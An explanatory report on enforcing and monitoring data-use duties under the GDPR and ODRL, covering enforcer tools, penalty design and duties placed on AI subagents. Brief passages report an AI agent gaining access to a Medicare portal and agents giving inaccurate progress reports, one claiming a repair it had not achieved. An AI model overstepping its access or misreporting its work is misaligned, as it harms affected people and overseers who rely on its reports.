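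The enforcer runs on a privacy platform separate from the organisation that holds the data. In principle, A could choose who runs that platform while agency B runs the application, but B would then have to accept commands from outside. Hublet and colleagues tested the design on three applications they had built, for microblogging, conference management and health records. They report that it added little running time or programming work.

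The 2023 system used an older enforcer, EnfPoly, which can act only in response to an event. Suppose a citizen requests erasure on day 10, the limit is 30 days, and the application reports no further events until day 50. EnfPoly could not order the erasure until day 50, ten days late, unless something else sent it regular events. Requiring erasure as soon as the request arrives would avoid this delay, but the organisation would then have no time to check whether an exception applies.

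### From a request to a command

In 2024, Hublet and colleagues put their method of sending commands before a clock tick into a tool called WhyEnf. They write the rule for erasure as

□ ∀*c*, *d*, *u*: deletion_request(*c*, *d*, *u*) → ◇[0,30] delete(*c*, *d*, *u*)

The symbol □ means "at all times" and ◇[0,30] means "at some point in the next 30 days". The letters stand for a category of data, a data item and a user. The formula means that whenever a user requests the deletion of an item, the system must delete it within 30 days.

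In their worked example, user 1 requests the deletion of an item on day 10. The enforcer checks the rule and finds that the request has no matching deletion yet. Since a later deletion would still satisfy the rule, it stores a pending duty with the item, the user and the time left:

| Day | What the enforcer receives | Time left | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Deletion request | 30 days | None |
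| 11 | Clock only | 29 days | None |
| 39 | Clock only | 1 day | None |
| 40 | Clock only | 0 days | Delete the item |
| 50 | Use of a different item | No pending duty | None |

On day 40 the enforcer can no longer postpone the duty, so it sends a command to delete the item and removes the duty from its list. If the organisation had deleted the item on day 25, the enforcer would have detected the event, cleared the duty and sent no command.

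WhyEnf waits until day 40 because it is designed to intervene only when it must. That leaves no time to recover from a fault. If the disk is offline that evening, the command fails and the deadline passes. An organisation with a 30-day duty could write 25 days into the rule and keep the other five for repairs.

The formula is also less strict than the GDPR, which requires an answer without undue delay and normally within one month. An organisation that always waits until the last day to answer satisfies the formula but may still be causing undue delay. A month can also be shorter than the formula's 30 days. A request that arrives on 31 January is normally due on the last day of February, before the 30 days are over.

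One command can create another duty. Under the 2023 rules, an application that erases an item it has shared must notify the other holders. The enforcer therefore has to check the rules again after causing an erasure and send the notices. It must also avoid rules under which each action requires another without end, which is also a danger in Pontual's unrestricted chains of duties. A later version of the tool rejects a rule under which every event numbered *x* would trigger a new event numbered *x* + 1.

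### What the tests covered

To test WhyEnf, Hublet and colleagues replayed a log from a real system that handled applications. After preparation, the log contained 5,630 events over 515 days. They applied seven rules based on the GDPR and sped up the replay until WhyEnf could no longer keep up. The table gives the results for each rule at the highest speed WhyEnf could handle.

| Rule | What the enforcer does | Events per second | Longest delay |
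|---|---|---|---|
| Delete collected data eventually | Causes deletion | 632 | 14 ms |
| Use data only after consent or a claim of another legal ground | Blocks use | 405 | 15 ms |
| As above, but withdrawn consent no longer counts | Blocks use | 51 | 96 ms |
| Inform people whose data is collected | Causes notice | 202 | 13 ms |
| Delete within 30 days of a request | Causes deletion | 632 | 19 ms |
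| Notify other holders within 30 days of a request | Causes notice | 202 | 26 ms |
| Eventually use all collected data | Nothing | Not enforceable | Not enforceable |

The last rule stands for data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should not collect data it does not need. The enforcer can block the use of data, but it can neither make anyone use the data nor block its collection. The first rule has no deadline, so the user has to choose one for the enforcer to apply.

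The enforcer was fast enough, taking less than two minutes to process the 515 days of events even for the slowest rule. The two deletion rules were fast to enforce because they require only a list of pending duties, whereas the rule on withdrawn consent requires the enforcer to store earlier events.

The test provides less evidence about compliance. The researchers had no access to the system that produced the log, so no application carried out the commands. They assumed that the enforcer could cause deletions and notices. They also had to interpret some entries under the GDPR, for instance by treating "Abort" as both a withdrawal of consent and a request for deletion. The log contained only eight deletion requests. It contained no notices to users or other holders, so the enforcer had to supply every notice the rules required.

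A successor called EnfGuard followed in 2025. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, added the ability to count events, call outside functions and define a term once for repeated use. EnfGuard can therefore apply a rule such as "raise an alert if a data centre has restarted its servers unusually often in the past 30 minutes". On a collection of 39 policies, they report the following coverage:

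| Tool | Policies supported | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| EnfPoly | 7 | Prevent and cause events, but only in response to other events |
| WhyEnf | 17 | Prevent events, and cause them at any time |
| EnfGuard | 39 | The same, with counting and outside functions |
| MonPoly | 31 | Detect breaches only |

EnfGuard kept up with the logs' original speed for all but one of the policies. It could process more than 1,000 events per second for most of the simpler rules, but between 20 and 200 for many that involved counting or frequent commands. The longest delay was under 100 milliseconds in all but four of the cases where it kept up. On a formula that combined the GDPR rules, it processed 810 events per second, compared with 25 for WhyEnf.

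The same comparison revealed a fault in WhyEnf, the older tool, which returned incorrect results on test cases for two of its 17 supported policies. Hublet and colleagues had proved their algorithm sound, but the proof did not rule out errors in the program. A provider should therefore ask for tests as well as proofs, including test cases whose correct command is known in advance.

### Truthful reports and obedience

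Every result so far is valid only if the system that holds the data reports its events truthfully and obeys the enforcer's commands. Hublet and colleagues divide this condition into three requirements: the system must report every action the rules refer to, carry out every action the enforcer may cause, and hold back every action the enforcer may suppress.

Software can check whether a rule is enforceable once someone has stated which events are causable and suppressable. A programmer has to confirm that this statement is true of the actual system, because the software cannot, and a lawyer has to confirm that the rule expresses the law. The researchers' case study, which rewrote an existing formal version of parts of the GDPR, did not yet involve legal experts.

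When a rule is unenforceable, they suggest first trying to give the enforcer more control over the system, and changing the rule only if that fails. If B's deletion is not causable, A could likewise ask B to connect its storage to an enforcer before considering a weaker duty.

The connection between the rules and the system can fail. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues (2025) give the example of Optus, an Australian telephone company. In 2022, an attacker stole the personal data of about a third of Australia's population from Optus. The company had an access-control mechanism, but because of a coding error, an old interface on the internet did not call it, so the attacker could retrieve millions of records without passing the check.

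The same could happen to a deletion rule. Suppose B accepts deletion requests through a web form and by e-mail, but only requests made through the form reach the enforcer. A request by e-mail then creates no pending duty, so the enforcer never orders the deletion, and its log still shows full compliance. An error can also occur when an order is carried out, for example if "delete" removes the row from B's main database but leaves the extracts in place.

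To find such errors, Hublet and colleagues describe the translation between system and enforcer as a separate step with its own conditions for correctness. The enforcement point intercepts an action, such as writing to a database, and translates it into an event that the rule mentions, such as "use". The decision point lets the event pass, changes it or removes it. The enforcement point then translates the result back into actions, which the system performs. Hublet and colleagues also supply a library for Python programs and checklists for auditors.

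If B used this method, A's auditor could check, at each point where B's code handles the record, whether the action produces the right event and whether the command reaches every copy it should. This could reveal a forgotten e-mail route before the first request went missing, though it would not reveal a copy on a memory stick in a drawer.

### How a monitor tracks a duty

If B agrees to report what happens to its files, A can use a monitor, which decides from the reports whether B has met its duty. Take the rule that B must delete each record within 90 days of its release:

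□ ∀*r*: release(*r*) → ◇[0,90] delete(*r*)

The monitor adds a duty to its list whenever A releases a record. It clears the duty if it learns of the deletion in time, and reports a breach if the deadline passes first. With two records, the list could develop like this:

| Day | What the monitor learns | Pending duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A releases record 1 | Record 1, due on day 90 | None yet |
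| 10 | A releases record 2 | Record 1, due on day 90; record 2, due on day 100 | None yet |
| 80 | B deletes record 1 | Record 2, due on day 100 | Duty for record 1 fulfilled |
| 101 | Day 100 is over | None | Breach for record 2 |
| 105 | B deletes record 2 | None | The breach stands |

The monitor needs a clock to report the breach on day 101. If it gets the date only from the entries in B's log, and B's system writes nothing between day 95 and day 120, the monitor cannot report the breach until day 120. A daily entry containing only "still running" solves this, and its absence alerts A if B's reports stop altogether.

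If the report of a deletion is lost, the monitor flags a breach that did not happen, as with the lost confirmation in outsourcing. With a duty to refrain, a lost report instead hides a real breach. If B forwards the record against the rules and the report is lost, the monitor flags nothing, so A should not take the lack of an alert as evidence that B never forwarded it.

Hilty and colleagues built such a monitor in 2007 and believed it was the first application of this kind of monitoring to usage control. Software on the recipient's side sends signals, and the provider's monitor compares them with the duties. For each duty, the monitor builds a *timed automaton*, a diagram of states and permitted steps with a clock. A signal moves the automaton from one state to the next. The recipient has broken the duty if the diagram has no step for the signal, and has fulfilled it if the automaton reaches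 a final state. The monitor can then stop tracking that duty and, after a breach, trigger the penalty.

The time needed to build an automaton usually grows exponentially with the length of the rule, but running it afterwards takes little computation. This suits a provider that writes a few rules and applies them to many records. Hilty and colleagues also added counters for limits such as "play the film at most five times", so a limit of 5,000 takes no longer to monitor than a limit of five.

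In a test, a prototype handled 1,000 duties at once, with a signal arriving every 150 milliseconds on average. It processed each signal in less than 100 milliseconds on a modest laptop processor of the time, although it had not been optimized for speed. If A released 500 records with one deletion duty each, it would have half as many duties to track as the prototype did. The test did not address whether recipients would send accurate signals.

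Speed is also no longer a reason to prefer monitoring to enforcement. In the WhyEnf tests of the 30-day deletion rule, a comparable monitor took up to 434 milliseconds to respond, even at a slower replay speed, while the enforcer took up to 19. Monitoring remains useful mainly because B can agree to it without giving up control of its files.

### Nokia's phone-data campaign

Nokia's data collection campaign in Lausanne provided a larger test. The company gathered data from participants' mobile phones and kept it in several databases, so an insertion or deletion in one could require a matching change in another. In *Monitoring Data Usage in Distributed Systems* (2013), Basin, Harvan and colleagues wrote data-use policies in temporal logic and checked the system's logs against them.

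Hublet and colleagues later used 11 of these policies and one day of the log to test EnfGuard. That day contained 9,458,824 events, or about 109 per second. EnfGuard could process more than 3,000 events per second under every policy, and its longest delay was 29 milliseconds. WhyEnf was too slow for one of the policies on deletion, and MonPoly, the monitor, was too slow for one of the policies on insertion. Because these tests replayed recorded events, they show that EnfGuard could have kept pace with Nokia's system, but they don't show whether Nokia's databases would have carried out EnfGuard's commands.

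When there are several databases, a monitor also has to put the entries from several logs in order. Suppose B's main database records the deletion of a citizen's record at 14:03:07, and its statistics database records the arrival of a copy in the same second. The monitor cannot tell from the timestamps which happened first. If the copy arrived before the deletion, a later step may remove it together with the original. If it arrived afterward, the statistics database has received a record that B no longer meant to keep.

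A monitor could check every possible order of events, but the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of events. If two databases each record ten events in one second, and the order within each log is known, there are 184,756 ways to merge the logs. Basin, Harvan and colleagues showed that checking all orders is intractable in general. They also identified kinds of policies for which checking one merged log is enough to get the right answer.

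Inaccurate clocks cause a related problem. If the clock that records B's deletions runs two minutes behind the one that records requests, a deletion one minute after a request will appear to precede it. The monitor would then wait for a deletion that has already happened and eventually report a breach. B can reduce the risk by synchronising its clocks, and A can help by giving each release a number that B repeats in its report of the deletion. The monitor can then match the two events even if their timestamps are in the wrong order.

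A 90-day deadline is less sensitive to such errors than a rule about which of two events came first. A few seconds matter to the deadline only if B deletes the record close to midnight on the last day. A rule such as "do not copy the record after a deletion request" always depends on the order of the two events, so A should ask how B's systems establish it.

### When only the recipient sees the start

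Some duties, unlike the duty to delete, begin when something happens on B's side. If an intruder copies the record from B's server on day 20, A's monitor receives no signal, and B may not notice either.

Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data must notify the supervisory authority of a data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If it takes longer than 72 hours, it must give reasons. An organisation that only processes data on another's behalf must inform that organisation without undue delay once it becomes aware of a breach.

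Whether A hears of the intrusion therefore depends on B's role. If B handles the record for A, it has to tell A. If B uses the record for its own statistics and decides how to do so, it has to report the intrusion to the supervisory authority, and A may hear nothing unless the agreement also requires B to tell A.

As a formula, the duty looks like the one for deletion:

□ ∀*x*: aware(*x*) → ◇[0,72h] notify(*x*)

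Software could start the countdown and send the notice, but someone must first enter the event "aware". Awareness is a judgment about what B's staff knew, and no sensor records it. European guidance treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A strange entry in a server log may not be enough, so the countdown may start only after B has investigated it. B should begin that investigation promptly, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether it did.

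The authority can check later when B became aware of a breach, because the GDPR requires organisations to document their breaches. It can compare the date B gives with B's e-mails and security alerts. This works only for breaches the authority learns about. If B never reports a breach, the authority has no notice from which to detect a missed deadline.

Whether a notice is late can depend on which event starts the time limit, as a case from 2026 shows. In September, the AI company OpenAI notified the Australian government that one of its agents, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had gained access in June to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The notice came at least two months after the access, so it would have missed a 72-hour limit that ran from the access itself. If the limit ran from awareness, as it does in the GDPR, whether the notice was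 late would depend on when OpenAI discovered what the agent had done.

The operator of a portal may have such an access in its logs without recognising it as a breach, because an agent that uses a valid login can look like any other visitor. For A, logs therefore make the starting event observable only if someone can tell from them what happened.

A provider can choose a different event to start the clock, but each choice has a weakness:

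| The clock starts | Who can see the start | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When the incident happens | Possibly nobody at the time | The recipient can miss the deadline before it knows of the incident |
| When the recipient becomes aware | The recipient | The recipient can gain time by not investigating |
| When the recipient's software raises an alert | The recipient, and later an auditor | Many alerts are false, and some incidents raise none |
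| On a fixed day each week | Both parties | The recipient may report "no incidents" because it has not found any |

A can combine several of these. It could require B to notify it within 72 hours of becoming aware, to investigate every serious alert within a day, and to send a statement each Friday even if nothing has happened. A's monitor can check only the arrival of the Friday statement by itself. A needs B's alert log to check the other two duties, so the agreement should require B to keep that log where B's administrators cannot change it.

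## Responding to a missed duty

Once a monitor or an auditor reports that agency B has kept the citizen's record past day 90, agency A can no longer make B meet the deadline. A can still press B to delete the record, penalize B for the breach, or stop sending B data. Computer scientists call such a response a *compensation*, or compensating action, whether or not it compensates anyone.

The idea goes back to Minsky and Lockman's 1985 proposal for privileges with obligations. Humenn (2002) summarised it in *Re: Obligations*, an e-mail to the XACML mailing list, as a deed, a deadline, and a sanction that applies if the deed is not done by the deadline. Humenn was objecting to a proposal that the enforcement point should refuse access whenever it could not carry out every obligation, because it might be impossible to tell beforehand whether it could carry out a duty such as deleting a record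 after 60 days. Humenn preferred to grant access and attach a sanction, which could not be a refusal because the user would already have had the access. XACML nevertheless requires the enforcement point to refuse access if it cannot carry out every obligation.

### One rule from access to default

*Provisions and Obligations in Policy Management and Security Applications* (Bettini, Jajodia and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that grants a request once the user has met a rule's provisions and accepted its obligations. The system then monitors the obligations and takes a compensating action if the user defaults. It might lower the user's reliability rating, which works like a credit rating, or replace the missed duty with a more demanding one. It could also inform the authorities or end the policy, which would end the user's service. A user who pays on time may get a thank-you message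 and a better rating.

One of their example rules governs a website where companies negotiate contracts. In simplified notation, it reads

modify(*s*, *c*) ← read(*s*, *c*) ∧ manager(*s*) ∧ issuer(*s*′, *c*)

A manager *s* who can read a contract *c* may change it after two provisions are met. She must register at a higher security level, and she or the site must notify the supplier *s*′ that issued the contract. If the supplier accepts her changes, she has an obligation to sign within 5 days. Bettini and colleagues attach no compensation to this rule, so the responses from day 8 in the table are an illustration based on their list.

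| Day | Event | Duty to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manager registers and accepts the duty, the site notifies the supplier, and the manager changes the price | Accepted, not yet due |
| 2 | The supplier accepts the new price | Due by the end of day 7 |
| 8 | The site has no signature. It lowers the manager's rating and gives her until the end of day 10, for a fee of €100 | Missed, then replaced by a costlier duty |
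| 11 | The site has neither the signature nor the fee. It withdraws the manager's right to change contracts and tells the supplier | Missed again |

The supplier still has no signed contract on day 11. The site can lower the rating and withdraw the right by itself, but it needs the manager's cooperation to collect the fee.

Bettini and colleagues point out that the site has to inform the manager before it can replace her duty with a stricter one. Settling the response in advance is simpler. Pretschner and colleagues require the recipient to accept the possible compensations before the provider releases anything. They also keep two versions of the policy, a high-level one containing what the provider wants, such as deletion, and a low-level one that adds what the provider will enforce, such as a penalty after a detected breach.

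The contract site can also avoid imposing some duties. Under another rule, a manager who issued a contract may change its terms after ordinary registration, with no duty to sign later. If she qualifies under both rules, the system adds up the weights the administrator has assigned to each rule's conditions and offers her the route with the lower total, in this case ordinary registration. A provider that expects people to miss a certain duty could give it a high weight, so that the system imposes it only when no other route has a lower total.

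### Consequences and remedies in ODRL

ODRL, the policy language in the Solid prototype, has separate terms for responses to missed duties and to forbidden acts. *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for the language, defines a *consequence* as a further duty that arises when someone does not fulfil a duty, and a *remedy* as a duty that arises when someone infringes a prohibition.

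In the standard's example of a consequence, a person who fails to delete a document as required must still delete it and must also pay €10 to a charity. The person has fulfilled the duty only after doing both. (The explanation of the example names the party that imposed the duty as the payer, apparently by mistake.)

A remedy works differently because nobody can take back a forbidden act. In the standard's example, an organisation must not index a dataset, and if it does, it must anonymise the dataset. The prohibition then returns to the state "not infringed". This final state no longer shows that a breach occurred, so a provider that wants to rate its recipients should keep its own record of breaches.

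A missed deadline complicates consequences because B can no longer complete the original duty. If B had to delete the record by 30 May, deleting it in June does not satisfy that condition. W3C illustrates this problem with an example of late data and a $100 fine, and recommends that software provide some way to fulfil the original duty afterwards. A can solve the problem by setting a second date in the agreement: "If any copy remains after 30 May, B must delete it by 10 June and pay €500."

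The standard explains all this in ordinary prose, which two programs may interpret differently. *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)* (Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, 2025) proposes mathematical definitions for the main parts of the language, though these are not part of the standard. Under the proposed definition, a duty is fulfilled when exactly the specified parties perform the required kind of action on exactly the specified objects, within the duty's constraints. Deleting two of three files would therefore not fulfil a duty to delete all three.

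In *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*, written for a W3C workshop in July 2026, Bonatti, Fornara and Harth list seven questions that the standard leaves unsettled, several of which affect missed duties. If a duty names two parties, the standard does not make clear whether they must act together, either may act for both, or each must act separately. If B and its storage company must pay A a €500 penalty, A could therefore receive either €500 or €1,000.

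Duties attached to a permission raise another problem. The standard calls such a duty a precondition, so Bonatti and colleagues formalised it as something the recipient must do before using the permission. Under that reading, a permission to collect personal data cannot carry a duty to delete it within a month. The term might mean only that the recipient must agree to the duty beforehand, but the standard does not define such an agreement. A can avoid the problem by making deletion an obligation of the policy as a whole, as the W3C does in its €10 example.

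That example has no deadline, though, so B would never definitely be in breach and the €10 would never definitely fall due. *Formal Semantics*, a draft by a W3C community group, gives a similar result for a duty to pay €500. If the party has not paid, the duty's state is "not-set" rather than "violated".

Adding a deadline as a constraint may not be enough. Under the draft, an obligation is active only while its constraints hold. If the constraint is "before 31 May", B's duty stops being active on 31 May, when the consequence should begin. Software would need a further rule to record the breach. The draft mentions consequences and remedies but gives no worked example, and its section on the report that the software should produce is still unwritten. Before relying on an ODRL product, A should test it with a missed deadline and check whether it reports that B owes anything.

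### When the penalty is missed too

If B does not delete the record, it owes A €500. Paying is another duty with a deadline, which B can also miss. A could add a charge for late payment, but B can ignore that too. Every penalty A adds, whatever its size, depends on B doing something it may not do.

Simon Godik, another member of the XACML mailing list, asked Humenn who would apply the sanction. Humenn imagined it would be whoever checks the obligation, and suggested that a policy might name one party to perform the duty and another to apply the sanction. The second party matters more, because the chain of penalties ends only with someone who can act without the help of whoever missed the duty.

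ODRL limits the chain by not allowing a consequence or a remedy to have a consequence of its own. This keeps policies simple, but if B fails to pay the €10, the policy specifies no further response. The failure may not be B's fault. Bonatti and colleagues note that one company's policy can require a payment that the bank's policy forbids.

Pretschner and colleagues classify compensations as enforceable. They define a compensation as a requirement that a certain action be triggered when the provider detects a breach. The provider can guarantee its own actions, such as sending an invoice, but it cannot guarantee that the consumer will pay.

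A therefore needs at least one response that it can carry out alone:

| Response | What A does | When it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold access | Refuses B's later requests | B needs no more data, or can get it elsewhere |
| Keep a deposit | Does not return money it already holds | The deposit is small compared with what B gains |
| Revoke a credential | Cancels the login or key that B uses on A's systems | B already has its own copy |
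| Lower a rating | Changes its own record of B's reliability | No later decision depends on the rating |

A deposit turns part of a later duty into a provision. A can require the money before it releases the record, when B still wants something from A. But A then has a duty to return the deposit if B complies, and B cannot force A to do so. The two agencies can instead give the money to a third party that pays it out on agreed evidence, such as an auditor's report, but both must then trust that party.

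A court can also end the chain, since it may be able to order a bank to pay A from B's account. This takes time, and A has to prove the breach. If both agencies belong to the same government, a penalty only moves public money between budgets, so suspending access may worry B's managers more.

### How large the penalty must be

Even a penalty that A can collect may be too small to influence B. Let *g* be what B gains by keeping the record, *p* the chance that A detects the breach and imposes the penalty, and *F* the size of the penalty. If B considers only the money, deleting the record is the better choice when

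*pF* > *g*, or equivalently *F* > *g*/*p*

Suppose the record is worth €10,000 to B and the chance of a penalty is 5%. To deter B, the penalty must then exceed 10,000/0.05 = €200,000, twenty times B's gain. With a penalty of €50,000, B can expect to lose only €2,500 and comes out €7,500 ahead on average by keeping the record.

The amount B can pay limits what A can achieve with a larger penalty. The table assumes that B has no more than €50,000.

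| Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed to deter B | Expected loss with a €50,000 limit | B's expected result from keeping the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over €1,000,000 | €500 | Gains €9,500 |
| 5% | Over €200,000 | €2,500 | Gains €7,500 |
| 10% | Over €100,000 | €5,000 | Gains €5,000 |
| 20% | Over €50,000 | €10,000 | Breaks even |
| 25% | Over €40,000 | €12,500 | Loses €2,500 |
| 50% | Over €20,000 | €25,000 | Loses €15,000 |

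With this limit, the chance of a penalty must exceed 20% to deter B, whatever amount the agreement specifies. If an audit detects a breach 80% of the time, A must audit more than a quarter of its releases. A €1 million penalty would not deter B if only one release in a hundred were audited.

The penalty must be even larger if B could be penalized by mistake. If B has a 1% chance of being penalized even after deleting the record, keeping the record adds only 4 percentage points to its risk, so the penalty must exceed €10,000/0.04 = €250,000 to deter B. An honest recipient may refuse to sign an agreement under which a single mistake by an auditor could cost it that much.

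A can reduce the amount by making B prove the deletion. Suppose B leaves a deposit, which A returns only if an auditor confirms that the record is gone. If the auditor wrongly confirms one in five of the records that B has kept, B loses the deposit in 80% of breaches. Any deposit above €12,500 is then enough, but the auditor must inspect every release.

Another method is to penalize B for every record it has kept once A discovers one. Suppose A has an independent 5% chance of finding each record. If A finds one, an auditor finds the rest, and B pays €50,000 for every record it kept. If B keeps five records, it gains €50,000, but A has a 23% chance of finding at least one, so B can expect to pay about €56,600. If B keeps only four, it gains €40,000 and can expect to pay about €37,100. This method does not deter B from keeping a few records, and it deters B from keeping records habitually only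 if B can pay €250,000.

Withholding access can be a large penalty when the two agencies deal with each other often. If B requests one record a month and each is worth €10,000 to it, a two-year exclusion costs it €240,000. That is enough to deter B even if the chance of detection is 5%, and A doesn't have to collect any money.

These figures depend on B knowing the odds and treating a 5% chance of losing €200,000 like a certain loss of €10,000. An official who fears for her job may be more cautious, while one who is sure that nobody will look at the disk may ignore the penalty.

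### Breaches that a penalty cannot put right

If B leaks the citizen's medical history, no payment or other action by A or B can make it secret again. The citizen suffers the harm, but a penalty written in the usual way goes to A. ODRL's €10 example names a charity as the recipient, and A's agreement could name the citizen instead. The money might pay for practical help, such as a new identity number, but it could not make up for every kind of harm. For data like this, A should consider keeping the record on its own server, because no response after a leak will be adequate.

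A response may also come too late to matter to the recipient. An agency that needs only one record does not fear exclusion, and neither did the hackers who extorted PowerSchool. In such cases, A has only the deposit or a legal claim. The claim is worth little if B has no money or has closed down, and an AI subagent may own nothing and cease to exist when its task is done.

As *p* falls towards zero, *g*/*p* grows without limit, so if A cannot detect the breach at all, no finite penalty is large enough. For example, if B keeps a copy on a memory stick in a drawer and never uses it openly, the penalty in the agreement makes no difference. Raising the penalty does not help in such cases, but spending money on detection can.

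Even when detection is certain, a recipient can treat the penalty as a price. If an overdue library book is worth $2 a day to a reader and the fine is $1 a day, the reader will sensibly keep the book and pay the fine. This may suit the library if nobody else wants the book. But if A charges B a one-time penalty of €5,000 for keeping a record worth €10,000 to B, A has in effect sold B the right to keep the record, which A may have had no authority to do.

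A can counter this by keeping the duty open, as an ODRL consequence does, and charging for every day of delay. At €200 a day, B will have paid as much as the record is worth after 50 days and will lose money on each further day. California's penalty of $200 a day for each unprocessed request works the same way. The rule should also be worded as "B must delete the record, and must also pay for any delay", because "B must delete the record or pay €5,000" would let B keep the data by paying.

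### What weaker penalties can still achieve

A penalty that fails to deter a recipient with €10,000 to gain may deter those with less to gain. At a 5% chance of detection, a €50,000 penalty deters anyone who would gain less than €2,500. Many recipients that keep data too long probably have no use for it and only save the cost of searching their backups. If the search costs €500, a penalty above €10,000 is enough. Organisations described faults to the European regulators, such as leaving backups out of deletion by default, that look more like saved effort than a plan to exploit the data. However, organisations that do exploit data are unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire.

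There is little direct evidence of how well penalties deter breaches. The GDPR violations that Hublet and colleagues cited show that fines have not stopped breaches, but they do not show how many more there would have been without fines. The health service audits in England are also a poor test of deterrence, because recipients had little reason to fear exclusion if, as reported, nobody had lost access after a breach.

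The Cambridge Analytica case offers some support for late repair, since staff deleted more of the data around the time of the second certificate. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Facebook's continued pressure had some effect. Late deletion cannot undo earlier uses of the data, but it prevents later intruders from finding the deleted copies.

The provider must also be willing to carry out its threat. If B needs citizens' records to pay benefits, A will hesitate to exclude it for two years, and B knows this. A can more credibly threaten to suspend new releases of non-essential data until an auditor confirms that the old record has been deleted. The suspension hurts B less, but A can begin it on day 91 without going to court, and B can end it by doing what it originally promised. In Oda's system for data streams, the suspension is automatic, so nobody at the provider has to decide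 whether to enforce the rule.

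## Placing duties on AI subagents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model can write a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or send a message. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model works from, called its *context*, and runs the model again. A parent agent can ask the software to start a subagent, which runs in its own loop with its own context, and give it part of the task.

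Suppose an insurer's parent agent is handling a complaint and sends a subagent to read the customer's file. The subagent must log the access within 60 seconds, delete its working copy and report what it found. Here the parent is the provider and the subagent is the recipient. Agency A could not see agency B's disks, but the insurer controls the machine the subagent runs on. Every file the subagent opens and every message it sends passes through the insurer's software, which can therefore detect, block or perform most of these actions.

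### Moving duties into the surrounding software

| Duty | What the software can see | What the software can do | Who should have the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the access within 60 seconds | The request to open the file | Write the entry itself, and withhold the file if that fails | The software |
| Delete the working copy | Files in the subagent's workspace | Erase the workspace and block transfers out of it | The software, for the copies it controls |
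| Report what the file contains | Whether a report has arrived | Reject a missing report, but not write a correct one | The subagent |

If the software writes the log entry before it hands over the file, the duty becomes a provision, and logging no longer depends on the subagent writing the entry within 60 seconds.

A duty to delete has to cover more places. The software can give the subagent a temporary workspace and erase it at the end, but the customer's details also remain in the saved transcript of the run and perhaps in the logs of the company that supplies the model. The insurer can erase its own transcripts. Like A, it must rely on a contract for the supplier's logs because it cannot inspect the disks.

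Only the subagent can write the report. The software can check that the report arrived and that its policy number matches the file, but not whether the subagent overlooked an important letter. The subagent should send the report before the deletion, so that the parent can still compare it with the file. The report also gives the parent a copy of some of the customer's data, which the parent must also delete.

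### AgenticRei: a duty attached to a permission

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe AgenticRei, a prototype that handles permissions and duties for AI agents. They point out that two widely used policy languages, Rego and Cedar, have no built-in way to express a duty that follows from a permission. In their main example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. AgenticRei deals with the request as follows:

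1. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the request and reduces it to who wants to do what to which object. It discards credentials from issuers the policy does not trust.
2. A policy engine outside the language model compares the request with the rules. It permits or prohibits the action, and refuses by default if no rule applies or something fails.
3. If the permission carries a duty, the engine returns the duty together with the permission.
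4. An "obligation manager" registers the duty with a deadline.
5. The software carries out the installation and adds the duty, as text, to the result the agent receives.
6. If the agent has not discharged the duty by the deadline, the manager starts an escalation, which could for instance alert a person.

AgenticRei enforces the permission to install, because no installation happens without the engine's approval, but it only tracks the duty to notify the security officer. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, whether the officer receives a notice still depends on what the language model does with a line of text. The agent also receives that text after the installation, although Joshi and colleagues describe the permission as conditional on accepting the duty. In this example, the software could send the notice itself.

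The manager also needs evidence that a duty has been fulfilled. Joshi and colleagues leave open what should count as evidence, but they propose a signed receipt from the officer's own system. If the manager relied on the agent's own report, it could record a notice as delivered when it never arrived.

In preliminary measurements on one machine, a complete decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The rule query took less than one millisecond, and communication between the components took the rest. The prototype does not yet verify the signatures on credentials, and its integration with production agent systems is unfinished. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the prototype on example policies and do not measure how often agents perform the duties they receive.

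### How often agents do what is left to them

Liu and Gabriel (2026) measured this in *PM-Bench*, which put agents through a simulated week with 81 tasks that fell due at a later time or event, while the agents went on with everyday activities. The best score was 65.1% on a measure that accounts for both missed tasks and actions that were not due. An automatic nudge every 30 simulated minutes led agents to take many actions that were not due, and the score was only 57.8%. When agents had to look for a cue other than the clock, such as a new message, even the best set-up performed only 15.8% of the tasks.

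A separate list of pending tasks helps. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents such a list and a step that decides at each moment whether a task is due. On the same simulated week, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 57% of due tasks without any memory system and 25% with theirs. An insurer could hardly accept a log with a quarter of its entries missing, though newer models may miss fewer. Bei and colleagues also caution that an agent can issue an action without achieving the action's purpose.

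The timing of a report matters too. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) compared three duties on the same scripted tasks. Models met a duty on their final reply 99.0% of the time. When they had to report at several stages, they gave a correct status sentence 43.7% of the time and a correct machine-readable report 57.4%, and most failures came before the end. The parent should therefore ask for findings at the end and let the software record progress along the way.

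A final report can still be wrong. In a customer-service test, GPT-6 Astra named the correct stage in every report during the work, but in only 48.1% of reports after the work was complete. Its wrong reports described finished work as unfinished. These figures ignore formatting errors that would have made a strict program reject all of the model's reports. Other models sometimes made the opposite error, and in one run an agent declared an internet connection repaired at 27.5 megabits per second when the task required 200.

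Language models sometimes comply with duties to act more reliably than with prohibitions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models formatting rules at the start of a long conversation. Mistral Large 3 always included a required incident number, while its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth. But the incident number was due in every response, so the model never had to wait for the right moment to include it. Software could also enforce the ban by checking each response before it is sent.

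### Checking an agent's actions against the GDPR

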